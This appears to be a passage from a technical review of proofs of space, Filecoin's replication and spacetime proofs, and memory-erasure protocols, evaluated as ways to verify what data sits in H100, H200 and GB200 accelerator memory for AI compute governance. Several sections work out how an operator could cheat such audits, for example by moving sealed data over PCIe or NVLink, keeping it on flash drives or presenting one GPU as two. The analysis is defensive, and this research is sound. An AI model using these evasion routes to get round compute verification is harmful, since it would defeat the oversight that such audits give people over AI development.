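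To get such a function, they assume that some problems solvable in exponential time require *nondeterministic circuits* of exponential size. A circuit is a network of logic gates for inputs of one fixed length. A nondeterministic circuit can also guess a hint and then only has to check it. Earlier work showed that this assumption gives generators whose output looks random to such circuits.

The generator's output must also be hard to compress. If it had a short version that expanded quickly, a circuit could guess that version, expand it and compare the result with the original. Few truly random strings have such a short version, so the circuit could tell the output from random strings, which contradicts the assumption.

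In the resulting protocol, the responder stores the string and builds a Merkle tree over it. It also prepares a short proof that the root belongs to the string the verifier asked for. The verifier later asks for random positions and sets a deadline. How much the protocol guarantees depends on the method used for the short proof:

- One version uses SNARGs, which are short proofs of a computation that need no back-and-forth, and also assumes that *one-way functions* exist. These are easy to compute and hard to invert. An honest responder stores N bits, and a cheat needs almost as many.
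- The other version needs only collision-resistant hash functions, for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. A cheat may then get by with N^(1/*c*) bits, where *c* is an unspecified constant. If *c* were 2, the guarantee for 80 GB would be 100 kilobytes.

Both theorems depend on unproven assumptions. Proving that one-way functions or collision-resistant hash functions exist would also settle whether P equals NP, which is still an open question. Ball and Guan present their work as showing that such protocols are possible in principle, not as a practical design. The theorems don't give times in seconds, so a verifier could not use them to set a deadline.

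### A plot in high-bandwidth memory

An original Chia plot is too large for an H100's 80 GB but fits into the 141 GB of an H200. The new format is more convenient because about 74 of its plots fit into 80 GB. Making them at the RTX 5090's speed would take about two and a half minutes. Plotting needs about 12 GB of working memory, so the GPU would have to make the last dozen plots elsewhere and copy them in, or get them from another machine.

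The verifier could give each claimed accelerator its own identifiers and then challenge one of the 74 plots at random. A responder that had not stored that plot could rebuild it in about two seconds with only 12 GB of memory, so a ten-second deadline would be useless. A half-second deadline would stop a single card of that speed, though perhaps not a group of cards sharing the work. To allow a longer deadline, the verifier could raise the strength of the plots by four steps. Rebuilding a plot would then take as much as 32 seconds, but filling the whole memory would take up to 40 minutes.

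The honest responder also needs time to complete its proof. Chia Network says this takes less than eight seconds on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small and cheap computer. An H100 server should be much faster, but the verifier would have to measure how long it takes before choosing a deadline.

A prompt answer would be good evidence that the responder was storing the plots somewhere, but very little evidence of what kind of memory held them. Two reads take less than a microsecond from an H100's HBM and about 0.2 milliseconds from a flash drive, assuming 100 microseconds per read. Irregular delays on a long-distance network can easily hide that difference. Two reads from a hard disk take about 20 milliseconds, so a strict deadline might exclude hard disks. It would not exclude server DRAM or flash drives, and a single 4 TB flash drive could hold the plots of fifty H100s.

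Chia's challenges don't test bandwidth either, because they have to work on hard disks. Chia Network says a typical disk writes at 250 MB per second and warns that farmers who take longer than eight seconds may answer too late. If the disk reads at the same speed, a farmer can read at most 2 GB from each disk in that time. An H100 reads that much from HBM in 0.6 milliseconds.

A verifier could instead send a seed that expands into millions of challenges, all due at the same time. With plots in the original format, the responder would then have to make enough scattered reads to keep its HBM in constant use, much as in Ethash. Compressing the plots would require much more computation, because the responder would have to rebuild missing data for every challenge. The new format is less suitable because each challenge takes about 60,000 hashes, so processor speed would probably limit the answers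 long before memory speed did.

Even a correct and prompt answer is evidence only of what the memory held at the time of the challenge. An operator who knows when the next test is due can delete the plots, use the memory for other work, and refill it with plots a few minutes before the test.

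## Filecoin's proofs of replication and spacetime

Filecoin is a market for file storage that runs on a blockchain. Clients pay *storage providers* to keep their files for months, and the network pays providers in new coins for the space they commit. Storing other people's data gives providers more ways to cheat than they would have with Chia plots, which contain nothing that anyone needs.

A client may pay for three copies of a file so that it survives if two disks break. If the copies are identical, the provider can keep one and use it to answer challenges about all three. *Proof of Replication* points out that the provider can also open accounts under several names and sell the same service more than once. It can keep nothing and download the file from another provider when challenged. Or it can act as its own client and claim to store a file that a short formula generates on demand.

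A *proof of replication* counters these tricks by making every copy different. The provider adds a separate key to each copy, and anyone can compute the keys, but only slowly. For example, in arithmetic modulo 11, where counting returns to 0 after 10, data with the value 5 is stored as 3 if the key is 9 and as 8 if the key is 3. A provider that kept only the first copy would have to compute both keys to produce the second.

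The cryptographer Ben Fisch examined the limits of this idea in *PoReps* (2018). A proof of replication can show that the provider has the data, but it can't by itself guarantee that several copies exist, because a provider with one copy and enough time can rebuild the others. That guarantee has to come from a deadline or from the cost of rebuilding.

### Sealing a sector

Filecoin's unit of storage is the *sector*, which holds 32 or 64 GiB. Providers *seal* a sector to turn its data into an encoded *replica*. Protocol Labs' *Filecoin Proof of Useful Space* (2023), a technical report from the company that designed the network, and Filecoin's *Stacked DRG Proof of Replication*, part of the official specification, describe the procedure. For a 32 GiB sector it works as follows:

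1. The provider splits the data into 2³⁰ pieces of 32 bytes and computes their Merkle root. It hashes this root with its own identifier, the sector's identifier and a recent random value. The result is the *replica ID*, which differs for every copy.
2. It labels a graph with 11 layers of 2³⁰ nodes each. Within a layer, each node has six parents: the node just before it and five earlier ones at varying distances. From the second layer on, each node also has eight parents scattered across the previous layer.
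3. Each label is a SHA-256 hash of the replica ID, the node's position and its parents' labels. The program repeats the parents' labels until there are 37 of them, so every hash has to work through 1,228 bytes.
4. The provider adds the labels of the last layer to the data, piece by piece. The sums are the replica.

Every node has its predecessor as a parent, so extra processors can't speed up a layer. Protocol Labs assumes that the fastest possible chip hashes 7.5 GB per second, or 32 bytes in about 4.25 nanoseconds. At that rate the 11 layers take 31 minutes. The software it describes takes three hours, although one server can work on 15 sectors at once.

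Because the layers are stacked, a provider that omits even a small share of the labels must do a long sequential computation to recover them. Within a single layer, depth-robustness guarantees a long path of missing labels only if at least 80% of the labels are missing. That path contains at least a fifth of the layer, or 215 million hashes in a row. The links between layers form an *expander* graph, so recomputing a smaller set of missing labels requires a larger set from the previous layer. Any set of up to a third of the nodes has at least twice as many parents in that layer, and for larger sets the share grows by at least 12 percentage points. A provider that lacks 5% of the last layer therefore needs 10% of the layer before it, then 20%, 40%, 52%, 64%, 76% and 88%. The full proof also allows for labels that the provider stored in earlier layers and for a few false ones, which brings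 the number of layers to 11.

Fisch (2018) introduced this construction in *Tight Proofs of Space and Replication* and showed that adding a few layers can make the undetected saving, or gap, as small as desired. Filecoin chose a gap of 20%, so its theorem covers only providers that keep less than 80% of a replica. For an 80 GB memory, that would guarantee 64 GB. Example parameters from Protocol Labs reduce the gap to 2.5%, which would guarantee 78 GB, using 12 layers and 552 sampled positions per audit.

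### Proving that the sealing was correct

The provider publishes a commitment to the labels and the replica. After 75 minutes, a public source of randomness selects 176 positions, and the provider must show that the labels there are correct in all 11 layers. If more than 3.9% of the labels in any layer are false, the provider has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing. If it fails, it loses a deposit worth 20 days of the sector's expected rewards.

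The wait prevents a provider from reading the random value first, sealing only the selected positions correctly, and then rewriting recent blocks so that its commitment appears to have come earlier. A verifier that picks the positions itself doesn't need the wait.

For each position, the evidence includes the labels of the node and its 14 parents in every layer, along with their Merkle openings, totalling about 7 MB per sector. Every computer in the network would have to check this evidence, so the provider instead sends a *SNARK*, a short proof that it carried out a computation correctly. According to the specification, the SNARK shows that the provider knows the labels, the parents' labels and the key at each position, and that all of them fit the published commitments. The network checks only this proof, but producing it takes a lot of computation. *stoRNA* (Rabaninejad, Abdolmaleki and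 colleagues, 2024) calls Filecoin's SNARKs expensive and points to newer designs that avoid them.

### Daily audits and thirty-second audits

A correct sealing shows only that the replica once existed. A *proof of spacetime* repeats the challenge so that the provider has to keep it. The interval should be so short, according to Filecoin, that discarding the data and fetching it again is not "possible, profitable, or rational". Filecoin runs two kinds of audit:

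| | WindowPoSt | WinningPoSt |
|---|---|---|
| When | every 24 hours | when a provider wins the right to add a block |
| Sectors audited | all of the provider's sectors | one, chosen at random |
| Positions per sector | 10 | 66 |
| Time to answer | up to 40 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Chance of passing with less than 80% stored | at most 35% | at most 0.1% |
| What deters regeneration | its cost | the deadline |

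For the daily audit, the network divides the day into 48 windows of 30 minutes and assigns each provider's sectors to windows in groups of up to 2,349. The random positions become known ten minutes before a window opens. One SNARK covers all 23,490 positions in a full group.

The 30-second audit relies on the 215 million sequential hashes taking longer than 30 seconds. Protocol Labs calculate that they take at least 35.7 seconds, but they use 4.5 nanoseconds per 32 bytes instead of their own figure of 4.25. The lower figure gives 33.8 seconds, so a chip only 13% faster than that figure assumes could regenerate the missing labels within the deadline.

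The daily audit leaves providers plenty of time to regenerate data instead of storing it, so Filecoin relies on storage being cheaper. The report estimates that regeneration costs 3.15 times as much as storage, but its arithmetic contains errors. At its stated prices, storing a sector for a day costs about 0.11 cents, and regenerating enough of it for the audit costs about 0.14 cents. The ratio is therefore only about 1.3, and cheating would become cheaper than storage if the cost of hashing fell by roughly a fifth.

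Frequent audits also burden the network. Baig and colleagues note that providers must constantly prove that they hold their space and that the blockchain must record the proofs, which they believe takes considerable resources. Filecoin reduces the work by accepting most daily proofs unchecked and giving anyone 15 hours to dispute them.

Network upgrades in 2025 and 2026 mostly changed the cost of sealing rather than the method. In April 2025, Filecoin (2025) announced a simple fee per sector, a fixed-percentage penalty for ending a sector early, and the removal of the batch balancer. Vaughan (2025), in *Filecoin News 113*, reported that providers could now cut their costs per sector by a factor of two to four by batching commitments and combining proofs. Since an upgrade on 27 May 2026, programs on the blockchain can check the status of any sector in real time, according to Filecoin (2026).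 The release notes for that upgrade list four proposals, none of which alters the encoding or the audit schedule. A further proposal, which would tie part of the providers' rewards to paid use, was accepted in September but had not yet been scheduled, according to Filecoin TL;DR's *Filecoin Network 2026 Overview Update* (2026).

### When cheating only has to cost more

Moran and Orlov, in *Simple Proofs of Space-Time and Rational Proofs of Storage*, build the economic argument into the definition itself. Their verifier doesn't learn whether the responder stored anything. It learns that the responder spent enough on some mixture of storage and computation:

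cost = γ × space-time + work.

Space-time is the amount of storage multiplied by how long the responder reserves it, and γ is the price of one unit of space-time, measured in units of work. A rational responder keeps the table only if storing it costs less than running the set-up again. Suppose a gigabyte of disk for a month costs as much as one hour of processor time. Storing a 100 GB table between monthly audits then costs as much as 100 processor hours, so the set-up must take more than 100 processor hours.

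The definition also covers a responder with many identities. An attacker runs the set-up for *n* identities, keeps a limited amount of data, and must later answer *n* verifiers with a limited amount of work. Moran and Orlov included this case because the original definition of a proof of space lets a responder reuse the same space for any number of proofs.

Their construction fills a table with entries that each take a fixed amount of work to compute. A designer can raise this amount without enlarging the table, so audits can be weeks apart. But the entries don't depend on each other, so a cheat could delete the table and recompute only the few entries the verifier requests. To prevent this, the responder must hash the entire table into a Merkle tree, with the verifier's fresh challenge as an input to every hash. The root of this tree then determines which entries the responder must reveal.

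Reading the whole table for each audit is a drawback on a hard disk, where reading 100 GB at 150 MB per second takes about 11 minutes. It is an advantage in a test of accelerator memory, because the verifier wants the responder to read the whole memory, and an H100 can read 80 GB in 24 milliseconds.

The economic guarantee itself transfers badly to accelerator memory. Test data that fills an H100's memory keeps the chip from running a model for as long as the data stays there. The operator could instead keep the data in host memory and copy it in over PCIe for each audit, which takes 1.25 seconds. Copying the model back takes another 1.25 seconds. Even an operator who cares only about money would do this unless the audits came less than about 2.5 seconds apart. An operator with something to hide might accept a much higher cost, and the definition doesn't protect against that.

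### Sealing a memory instead of a disk

Filecoin's sealing would at least prevent an accelerator from regenerating its contents between audits. Two 32 GiB replicas take up 69 GB of an H100's 80 GB, and nobody has to supply data because the network already allows sectors filled with zeros. The H100 could not seal the replicas efficiently itself, since the work is sequential and labelling one layer also requires the whole previous layer. A server could prepare them overnight and copy them into HBM in about a second.

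The method's weakness is that sealing protects against regenerating a replica, which takes at least half a minute, but not against moving a finished one, which takes about a second. The contents of an 80 GB memory cross PCIe in 1.25 seconds and NVLink in 0.18 seconds. Filecoin's interval of a day is almost half a million times as long as the NVLink transfer. With daily audits, the responder could keep the replicas on a flash drive and read ten random positions from it quickly enough that it would never have to load the replicas into HBM.

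### One accelerator with two identities

Suppose an operator claims two H100s, A and B, but owns only one. The verifier has given each claimed GPU its own set of sealed contents that fills 80 GB. The operator can hold only half of the 160 GB in HBM but keeps a full copy of both sets in host memory.

If the verifier always audits A and then B, the operator loads A's contents in advance. As soon as the audit of A begins, it can start to replace them with B's. To catch it, the verifier needs

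gap between challenges + deadline < time to move the contents.

The deadline has to cover an honest full read and some network jitter. If the verifier allows 20 milliseconds for jitter, the deadline is 44 milliseconds. The two challenges must then be less than 1.2 seconds apart if the spare copy is behind PCIe, and less than 0.13 seconds apart if it is behind a 450 GB/s link, such as the one between NVIDIA's Grace processor and Hopper GPU.

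The verifier can also choose A or B by a coin toss at unpredictable times. The gap then no longer matters, because the operator doesn't know which contents to load. If it loads only A's, it fails whenever the coin selects B, and its chance of passing ten audits is about one in a thousand. It could instead keep half of each set in HBM and fetch the other half of whichever set the verifier requests, so each audit must read enough data that fetching half of it takes longer than the deadline allows.

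| Claimed accelerator and link to the spare copy | Time to move the contents | Longest gap, known order | Least data per audit, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (80 GB), PCIe 5.0 | 1.25 s | 1.2 s | 2.7 GB |
| H100 (80 GB), 450 GB/s link | 0.18 s | 0.13 s | 25 GB |
| Rubin (288 GB), 1.5 TB/s NVLink | 0.19 s | 0.16 s | 71 GB |

The table assumes reads at the specified bandwidth and the same allowance of 20 milliseconds. The gaps apply to audits that read the whole memory. When reads are in random order, the verifier must choose new data each time, since the operator would otherwise keep only that part in HBM.

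Unpredictable audits force honest operators to keep the test data loaded all day, so they can't use their accelerators for anything else. A short session would be more practical. The verifier would announce it, give everyone a few seconds to load their data, and then challenge all the accelerators at once. A single H100 used for two identities would have to read 160 GB, which would take at least 48 milliseconds even if both sets of data fitted into its memory. This wouldn't stop a larger chip such as a Rubin GPU, which could hold three sets and read them all in 12.5 milliseconds.

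### Keeping the proof out of the timing

The responder also has to show that it read tens of gigabytes, but without sending them. A verifier could check this by combining the sealed contents with the method of Moran and Orlov. The verifier would send a fresh seed, and the responder would hash all its contents with that seed into a new Merkle tree and return the root before the deadline. As in MTP, the verifier would then pick 70 random positions and ask for the piece at each one, along with its openings in both the new tree and the tree from the sealing.

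Hashing the memory may take longer than reading it. SHA-256 needs well over a thousand simple operations for every 64 bytes, so an H100 would have to perform more than 50 trillion per second to hash 80 GB in 24 milliseconds. That is at least twice the rate that scrypt would need. If hashing stretched the audit to 0.2 seconds, a responder could copy the contents over NVLink in that time, and the auditor could infer little from the response time about where they had been stored. The test would need a function that takes much less computation than SHA-256.

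A SNARK would add far more delay if the responder had to finish it before the deadline. Filecoin allows 30 seconds to answer a WinningPoSt audit, including the SNARK, which is long enough to move the contents of an H100's memory across PCIe 24 times. A single verifier doesn't need a SNARK, because the raw openings for 66 positions in a replica are only about 150 KB. If many parties want to check the result, the responder can send the root by the deadline and the SNARK later. The root already commits the responder to an answer, so the SNARK can take minutes without allowing more time to move data.

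## Proofs of secure erasure, tried on H200 memory

A proof of space shows that a responder has set aside a certain amount of storage, but not how much more it has. A *proof of secure erasure* is meant to show that no memory is left over. The device fills all its memory with data the verifier chose, then proves that it did so. The memory's earlier contents can't survive because there is no room for them.

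Researchers designed these protocols for sensors and other cheap networked devices, which can be infected by malware and often have no security chip. An accelerator's memory is millions of times larger, but a verifier could use the same method to check that all of it was full at one moment.

### From random data to a short seed

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) describes the first such protocol, which Perito and Tsudik published in 2010. The verifier sends random data as large as the device's memory, with a secret key as the last part. The device uses the key to compute a short checksum of all the data, then returns the checksum. Because the key arrives last, the device has to store everything before it can start computing. If the key came first, the device could update the checksum as the data arrived and discard each piece.

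Sending the random data takes a long time on a slow connection. In 2011, Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs replaced it with a short seed, from which the device computes the labels of a graph. The number of steps in their method grows with the square of the memory size. In 2014, Karvelas and Kiayias made the number of steps grow only slightly faster than the memory size, but they could prove the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory, which would be 2.5 GB of an H100's 80 GB.

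Ordinary proof-of-space graphs have a similar weakness. A responder needs memory of order *m* log *m* to prove that it stores *m*, according to *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024). A cryptocurrency such as Chia can tolerate such a gap because it only has to compare farmers with each other. In an erasure protocol, malware could hide in the unproved part. Filecoin's stacked graphs leave a much smaller gap, but a device needs spare memory to compute them.

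All these early protocols also assumed that the device was isolated, because a connected device could keep its malware and let another computer produce the proof. Isolation requires jamming every radio channel or putting the device in a metal cage, but a server in a working data centre is connected to thousands of others.

### Filling in place, then one block at a time

Bursuc and colleagues replace isolation with the weaker assumption that any outside helper is too far away to receive a question and return the answer before the deadline. This is the only limit on the helper, which may have unlimited memory and computing power. It may communicate with the device while the memory fills up, and may even replace the device's entire memory contents between two questions.

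The protocol has three phases:

1. The verifier sends a seed. The device computes the labels of a graph and fills its memory with a chosen subset of them. This phase has no deadline.
2. The verifier asks for one randomly chosen label and times the reply. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds.
3. The verifier accepts if every label was correct and every reply arrived in time.

Each round asks for a single block because the device must be able to answer with a simple lookup. Ordinary depth-robustness guarantees one long path of missing labels, but a single question would rarely fall at the end of that path. Bursuc and colleagues therefore require many long paths. If the device should store *m* labels and keeps only *k* labels of any kind, at least *m* − *k* of the possible questions must each take at least γ sequential hashes to answer. A device that has kept 90% of what it should then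 fails at least one round in ten on average.

The device must also be able to compute the labels without spare memory, so the graph is built from *butterfly* networks, which make this possible. Suppose the memory has four slots. The device first replaces slots 1 and 2 with two new labels, each a hash of both old values, and does the same with slots 3 and 4. It then does the same with slots 1 and 3, and with slots 2 and 4. Every slot now depends on all four original values, and the device needed room for at most one extra label. In the full graph, it repeats such steps many times, overwriting the intermediate labels as it goes.

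The number of hashes the device can compute within one deadline is called *q*. If *q* is smaller than γ, the theorem limits a cheat's chance of passing to about

(share of the memory used for the proof)^(number of rounds).

A device with 100 KB of memory that hides 6 KB of malware has a less than one in a thousand chance of passing all 112 rounds. Replacing the memory contents between rounds doesn't help the device, since each question is random and independent of the earlier ones.

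This bound holds for responders that may compress and mix labels in any way but never guess. For unrestricted responders, a label of *w* bits counts for only *w* − log₂ *m* − log₂ *q* bits. The loss is small on a microcontroller but serious with billions of labels. For 130 GiB of 256-bit labels and the value of *q* in the H200 experiments below, each label counts for about 209 bits, so the general theorem leaves 24 GiB of the 130 GiB unproved. Bursuc and colleagues don't describe an attack that exploits this, and they leave closing the gap to future work.

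They also analyse a version of Perito and Tsudik's method with timed rounds. The verifier sends random data, so the proof needs no assumption about hash functions. It loses only about one bit per block, or roughly half a gibibyte for the same 130 GiB.

### Seven protocols on microcontrollers

Gil-Pons and co-authors ran seven erasure protocols on three small Texas Instruments chips, with a laptop connected over Bluetooth as the verifier. They erased only 2 to 8 KB, because larger amounts risked overwriting the running program. The table gives the total time on two of the chips, using the fastest hash function for each protocol.

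| Protocol | Memory filled from | Share erased | Needs isolation | 8 KB on the CC2652 | 2 KB on the F5529 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | random data | all, without a formal proof | yes | 23.2 s | 2.9 s |
| Karame and Li | random data | all, without a formal proof | yes | 23.3 s | 2.9 s |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs | seed | all | yes | 1.9 s | 10.0 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | seed | 1/32 | yes | 1.3 s | 16.7 s |
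| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | random data | 90% | no | 29.7 s | 6.8 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, full graph | seed | 90% | no | 8.7 s | 31.1 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, small graphs | seed | 90% | no | 7.2 s | 18.3 s |

No protocol was best on every device. On the CC2652, a faster chip with a slower Bluetooth connection, sending the data took most of the time, so the protocols with a seed performed best. On the F5529, the order was nearly reversed. The protocol with quadratic growth did well on both because their memories were small.

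The 90% in the last three rows comes from the number of rounds. The tests used 71, enough to catch a device that keeps more than a tenth of its memory for other data with 99.9% probability. Proving 99% would take hundreds of rounds, which the paper considers inefficient. On the CC2652, the 71 rounds took about 6.6 seconds of the full-graph version's 8.7-second run, or 93 milliseconds each. Inside a data centre, a round could take a millisecond or less, so hundreds of rounds would no longer be too slow.

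The choice of hash function mattered even more than the choice of protocol. For the full graph on the CC2652, filling the memory took 2.1 seconds with the chip's built-in SHA-256 circuit and 60 seconds with Ascon, a function designed for small devices. For large memories on a fast network, Gil-Pons and colleagues recommend the version that sends random data, but they extrapolated this from a few kilobytes.

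### The H200 experiments

Amodo Design, an engineering company, tried the graph protocol on a server with H200s in 2026. The aim was to help check whether a data centre has declared all its AI work, since a complete wipe would remove any hidden model or data. The company's report, by samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, starts with the problem that programs normally can't choose which physical memory they write to. The operating system gives each program virtual addresses, may move its data to disk, and may stop a program that takes too much memory.

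The engineers first built a minimal Linux system for a Raspberry Pi 5 and put the erasure program into its kernel. The program overwrote more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory. Mistakes about which memory was safe to erase crashed the machine.

They then compared hash functions on inputs of 56 to 192 bytes, since the protocol hashes a few labels at a time. They concluded that BLAKE3 was the only sensible choice on the GPU. On the server's 32-core AMD processor, Dual-AES-PRF was much faster because the chip has special instructions for AES encryption. They used BLAKE3 for HBM and Dual-AES-PRF for host memory. Each chip is slow at the other's function, which makes it harder for the GPU to rebuild missing labels in host memory, or for the processor to rebuild those in HBM.

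samdorey writes that Dual-AES-PRF meets the random oracle requirement, but this is doubtful. The function is based on CBC-MAC, which is secure only while its key is secret, and the responder must know the key to compute the labels. Someone who has the key, the output and all but one 16-byte block of the input can calculate the missing block. With a random oracle, that would be impossible. This does not by itself break the protocol, but the proof no longer covers the part that fills host memory.

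### Keeping *q* below γ

The engineers assumed a round trip of 1 millisecond, which they expected to be a safe overestimate. The processor computed 40.9 million hashes per second, so

*q* = 40.9 million × 0.001 = 40,900 hashes.

The graph allows only powers of two for γ, and the next one up is 65,536. For the GPU they used 32,768.

A single graph covering the whole memory would make γ far larger than necessary. For 130 GiB, roughly the memory of one H200, the device would have to compute 9.1 trillion labels to store 4.4 billion, or 2,084 for each one it keeps. The rest are intermediate labels that it overwrites along the way. At the processor's measured speed, this would take 61 hours.

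Splitting the memory into chunks, each with its own graph, reduces the work. A graph with *m* = 2^*k* stored labels needs (*k*² + *k* + 3) · 2^(*k*+1) − 2 hashes, according to Bursuc and colleagues, and γ also equals *m*. The table applies this formula to different chunk sizes, assuming that a cheat hashes at the processor's measured speed.

| Stored labels per graph (= γ) | Memory per graph | Hashes per stored label | Least time to rebuild a missing label |
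|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 billion | 128 GiB | about 2,100 | 105 s |
| about 1 million | 32 MiB | 846 | 26 ms |
| 65,536 | 2 MiB | 550 | 1.6 ms |
| 16 | 512 bytes | 46 | 0.4 µs |

The last row is the small-graph version used in the microcontroller tests. It suits a chip that can compute only a few hashes before the deadline, but a server processor would rebuild the graphs' labels thousands of times faster than the deadline requires.

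Chunks of 2 MiB reduce the number of hashes almost fourfold, but they speed up the fill more by letting many cores work at once. If 32 threads each reached the measured rate, filling 130 GiB would take about 31 minutes instead of 61 hours.

The margin between *q* and γ is narrow, so a responder with a chip that hashes 60% faster than the tested processor could discard labels and rebuild them before the deadline. Raising γ to about a million would widen the margin by making rebuilding take sixteen times longer, with only 54% more hashing.

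The theorem also counts every hash a device computes during a round, which is reasonable for a microcontroller with one core. The figure of 40,900 seems to be for a single core, and 32 cores or a GPU could compute far more in a millisecond. Extra cores should not help a cheat much, because the hashes along a path must be computed in order, but the additional hashes would still violate the condition *q* < γ as the theorem states it.

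### Forty-three minutes, without the disks

The company samdorey scaled the measurements up to one compute tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system and estimates that wiping all the memory except the disks would take 2,565 seconds, or about 43 minutes. It corrected this estimate because the first version of its report left out part of the requirement that only hard-to-rebuild labels may count. It has not yet run the wipe on a GB200.

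Disks take much longer to fill. The engineers filled a 1 TB flash drive advertised to write at 4,000 MB/s. After about 12 GiB, the speed dropped to between 70 and 180 MiB/s, and filling the whole drive took around 95 minutes. A GB200 tray with 15 TB of flash could therefore take more than 24 hours, although writing to several drives in parallel might shorten this.

The 43-minute estimate is useful only if the disks are absent or disconnected. A flash drive can usually deliver a block in well under a millisecond. If the verifier doesn't fill the drives too, the responder can store all the labels there and leave the accelerator's memory untouched. The responder could also store them on other machines it can reach, so the verifier has to fill the accelerator's memory, the drives and those machines at the same time.

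The wipe can never cover all memory, because the erasure program, the operating system and the GPU drivers must be stored in some of it. samdorey expects this to be less than 1 GiB in total with a minimal Linux system, but the company has not measured it and still has to reduce the space the GPU drivers take up. The engineers also have no method yet for wiping the memory in network switches.

The question rounds should be quick by comparison. For a 99.9% chance of catching a responder that keeps 1 GiB out of 130 GiB for itself, the verifier needs about 900 rounds, which take less than a second at 1 millisecond each. It must first compute the expected labels, but only for the chunks it asks about. One label from host memory takes 36 million hashes, or 0.9 seconds on one core of the tested processor, so 900 labels would take about 13 minutes.

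### Sending the data instead

For accelerator memory, the older method of sending random data may be better. The engineers rejected it because a whole rack has about 500 TB to fill, including disks, which would take two to three hours over a 400 Gb/s link. But the same link could fill the 141 GB of an H200 in 2.8 seconds, and a server with eight H200s and 1.5 TB of ordinary DRAM in less than a minute.

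The verifier could generate the data with a secret key and later recompute any block from the key, instead of storing all the data. The responder doesn't know the key, so it can't rebuild a missing block however fast it hashes, and *q* and γ no longer matter. The general proof would also leave much less memory uncovered than it does for the graph. The verifier would need its own equipment in the data centre, on a fast link, but timing replies to within a millisecond requires nearby equipment anyway.

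### Where a block can come from in a millisecond

Both methods test whether the responder can produce any block quickly, and a millisecond is a long time for a computer. The next table compares how long it takes to fetch one block from different places. The figures for server DRAM, a neighbouring server and the fast flash drive come from Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with risks from AI. Manjunath and Ramachandra M measured the HBM latency on an H100.

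| Where the block is | Time to fetch it | Within 1 ms | Within 10 µs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM in the same server | 70–200 ns | yes | yes |
| HBM, read by its own GPU | 353 ns | yes | yes |
| DRAM in a neighbouring server | 1–2 µs | yes | yes |
| Very fast flash drive | 3–6 µs | yes | yes |
| Ordinary flash drive | tens of µs or more | usually | no |
| Another site 50 km away | at least 500 µs | yes | no |

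With a 1-millisecond deadline, the theorem's "distant" helper has to be about 100 km away, so every other server in the building and every data centre in the same city counts as part of the device. Meeting the experiment's deadline therefore can't show that the labels were in the H200's memory, or even in the same server.

Cankaya groups memories into *response-time domains*. Two memories belong to the same domain if their response times differ by too little for the verifier to measure from its equipment's location. Moving the equipment closer to the server makes the domains smaller.

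In the best case, the verifier's probe sits directly at the server's network connection. A responder that keeps a block in a neighbouring server then has to fetch it by *RDMA*, which lets a network card read another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. This adds 1 to 2 microseconds. If the server uses tuned software that bypasses the operating system, the network card's timing varies by tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds. Cankaya estimates that the added delay is then about ten times as large as this variation.

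This is still a calculation, and Cankaya writes that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet used network timing to tell one server's DRAM or HBM from another's. Ordinary networking software or a few switches could add enough noise to hide the difference. Disconnecting the links between servers during the test instead would be simpler to reason about but would require someone on site. Placing one probe at every server would also be expensive, and Cankaya treats memory tests as an optional addition to monitoring the network traffic.

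Even a perfect probe could not distinguish HBM from host memory by timing single reads. Host DRAM has lower latency, so a shorter deadline would exclude HBM first.

### Counting all the memory at once

An erasure proof can still give some evidence about HBM if the verifier knows how much other memory there is. The server with eight H200s and 1.5 TB of DRAM has about 2.6 TB in total. If one GPU is missing, the responder lacks 141 GB, or 5.4% of the total. It would fail about one round in nineteen, and its chance of passing all 126 rounds would be less than one in a thousand.

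But the responder could replace the missing GPU with 141 GB of undeclared DRAM and pass every time. The proof sets a lower limit on the total memory the responder can use to answer before the deadline, but doesn't show what kind of memory it is. To rule this out, someone would have to open the server and count the memory modules, and they could count the GPUs at the same time.

The filling phase doesn't reveal the missing GPU either. It has no deadline in the protocol, and the theorem allows a helper to compute the labels and send them. A verifier could time this phase, but that would test how fast the responder can hash or receive data.

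To take advantage of HBM's speed, a verifier has to ask for a large part of the memory at once instead of one block per round. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses a test of this kind, *bandwidth-dependent hashing*, to detect whether data is in a GPU's own memory.

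## A test on the H100 that data stays in its own memory

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji, Holcomb and Tajik, February 2026) proposes a test for the secret use of GPUs to train or run AI models. The GPU's own usage counters can't rule this out, because whoever controls the server can reset or forge them. In the test, the verifier's data takes up most of the GPU's memory, leaving too little for a large model. If the operator moves the data out to make room for one, the GPU takes longer to answer the next challenge.

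### How a challenge works

1. Before the test, the responder loads a large, incompressible dataset of random numbers into the GPU's memory.
2. The verifier waits for a random time of up to two minutes, then sends a batch of fresh random nonces.
3. The GPU scrambles the dataset with a mask that depends on the nonces. It then runs many instances of Argon2id at once, in a keyed mode that mixes the dataset into every hash. Each instance makes one pass over 1 MiB of working memory with a single lane.
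4. The GPU joins all the results, hashes them with SHA-256 and returns one short digest.
5. The verifier checks the digest and the time it took to arrive.

Argon2id serves a different purpose here than in password hashing. Each instance uses 1 MiB, which is far too little to test an 80 GB memory, so the test has to rely on the dataset for that. The nonces stop the responder from preparing answers in advance, and Argon2id's scattered reads make caches less useful. As with scrypt, the verifier has to do the whole calculation in advance to know the correct digest, and here it also needs its own copy of the dataset.

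The random schedule is meant to make the operator keep the data in memory between challenges. Monfared and colleagues drew each waiting time uniformly from 0 to 120 seconds and saw no practical advantage in other distributions. However, a uniform wait makes it safer to cheat just after a challenge. An operator who uses the memory for something else during the first ten seconds after a challenge has an 8% chance of being caught. With exponentially distributed waits, also averaging 60 seconds, the chance would be 15%.

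### Results next to language models

The main experiment used an H100 and a 60 GB dataset. In the "hot" condition, the dataset was in HBM. In the "cold" condition, it was in host memory, and the GPU read it over PCIe. Across 550 measurements, the response times in the two conditions differed by more than 350 milliseconds. The difference remained clear when the challenge came over a network, and when the program had accessed the data shortly before the challenge.

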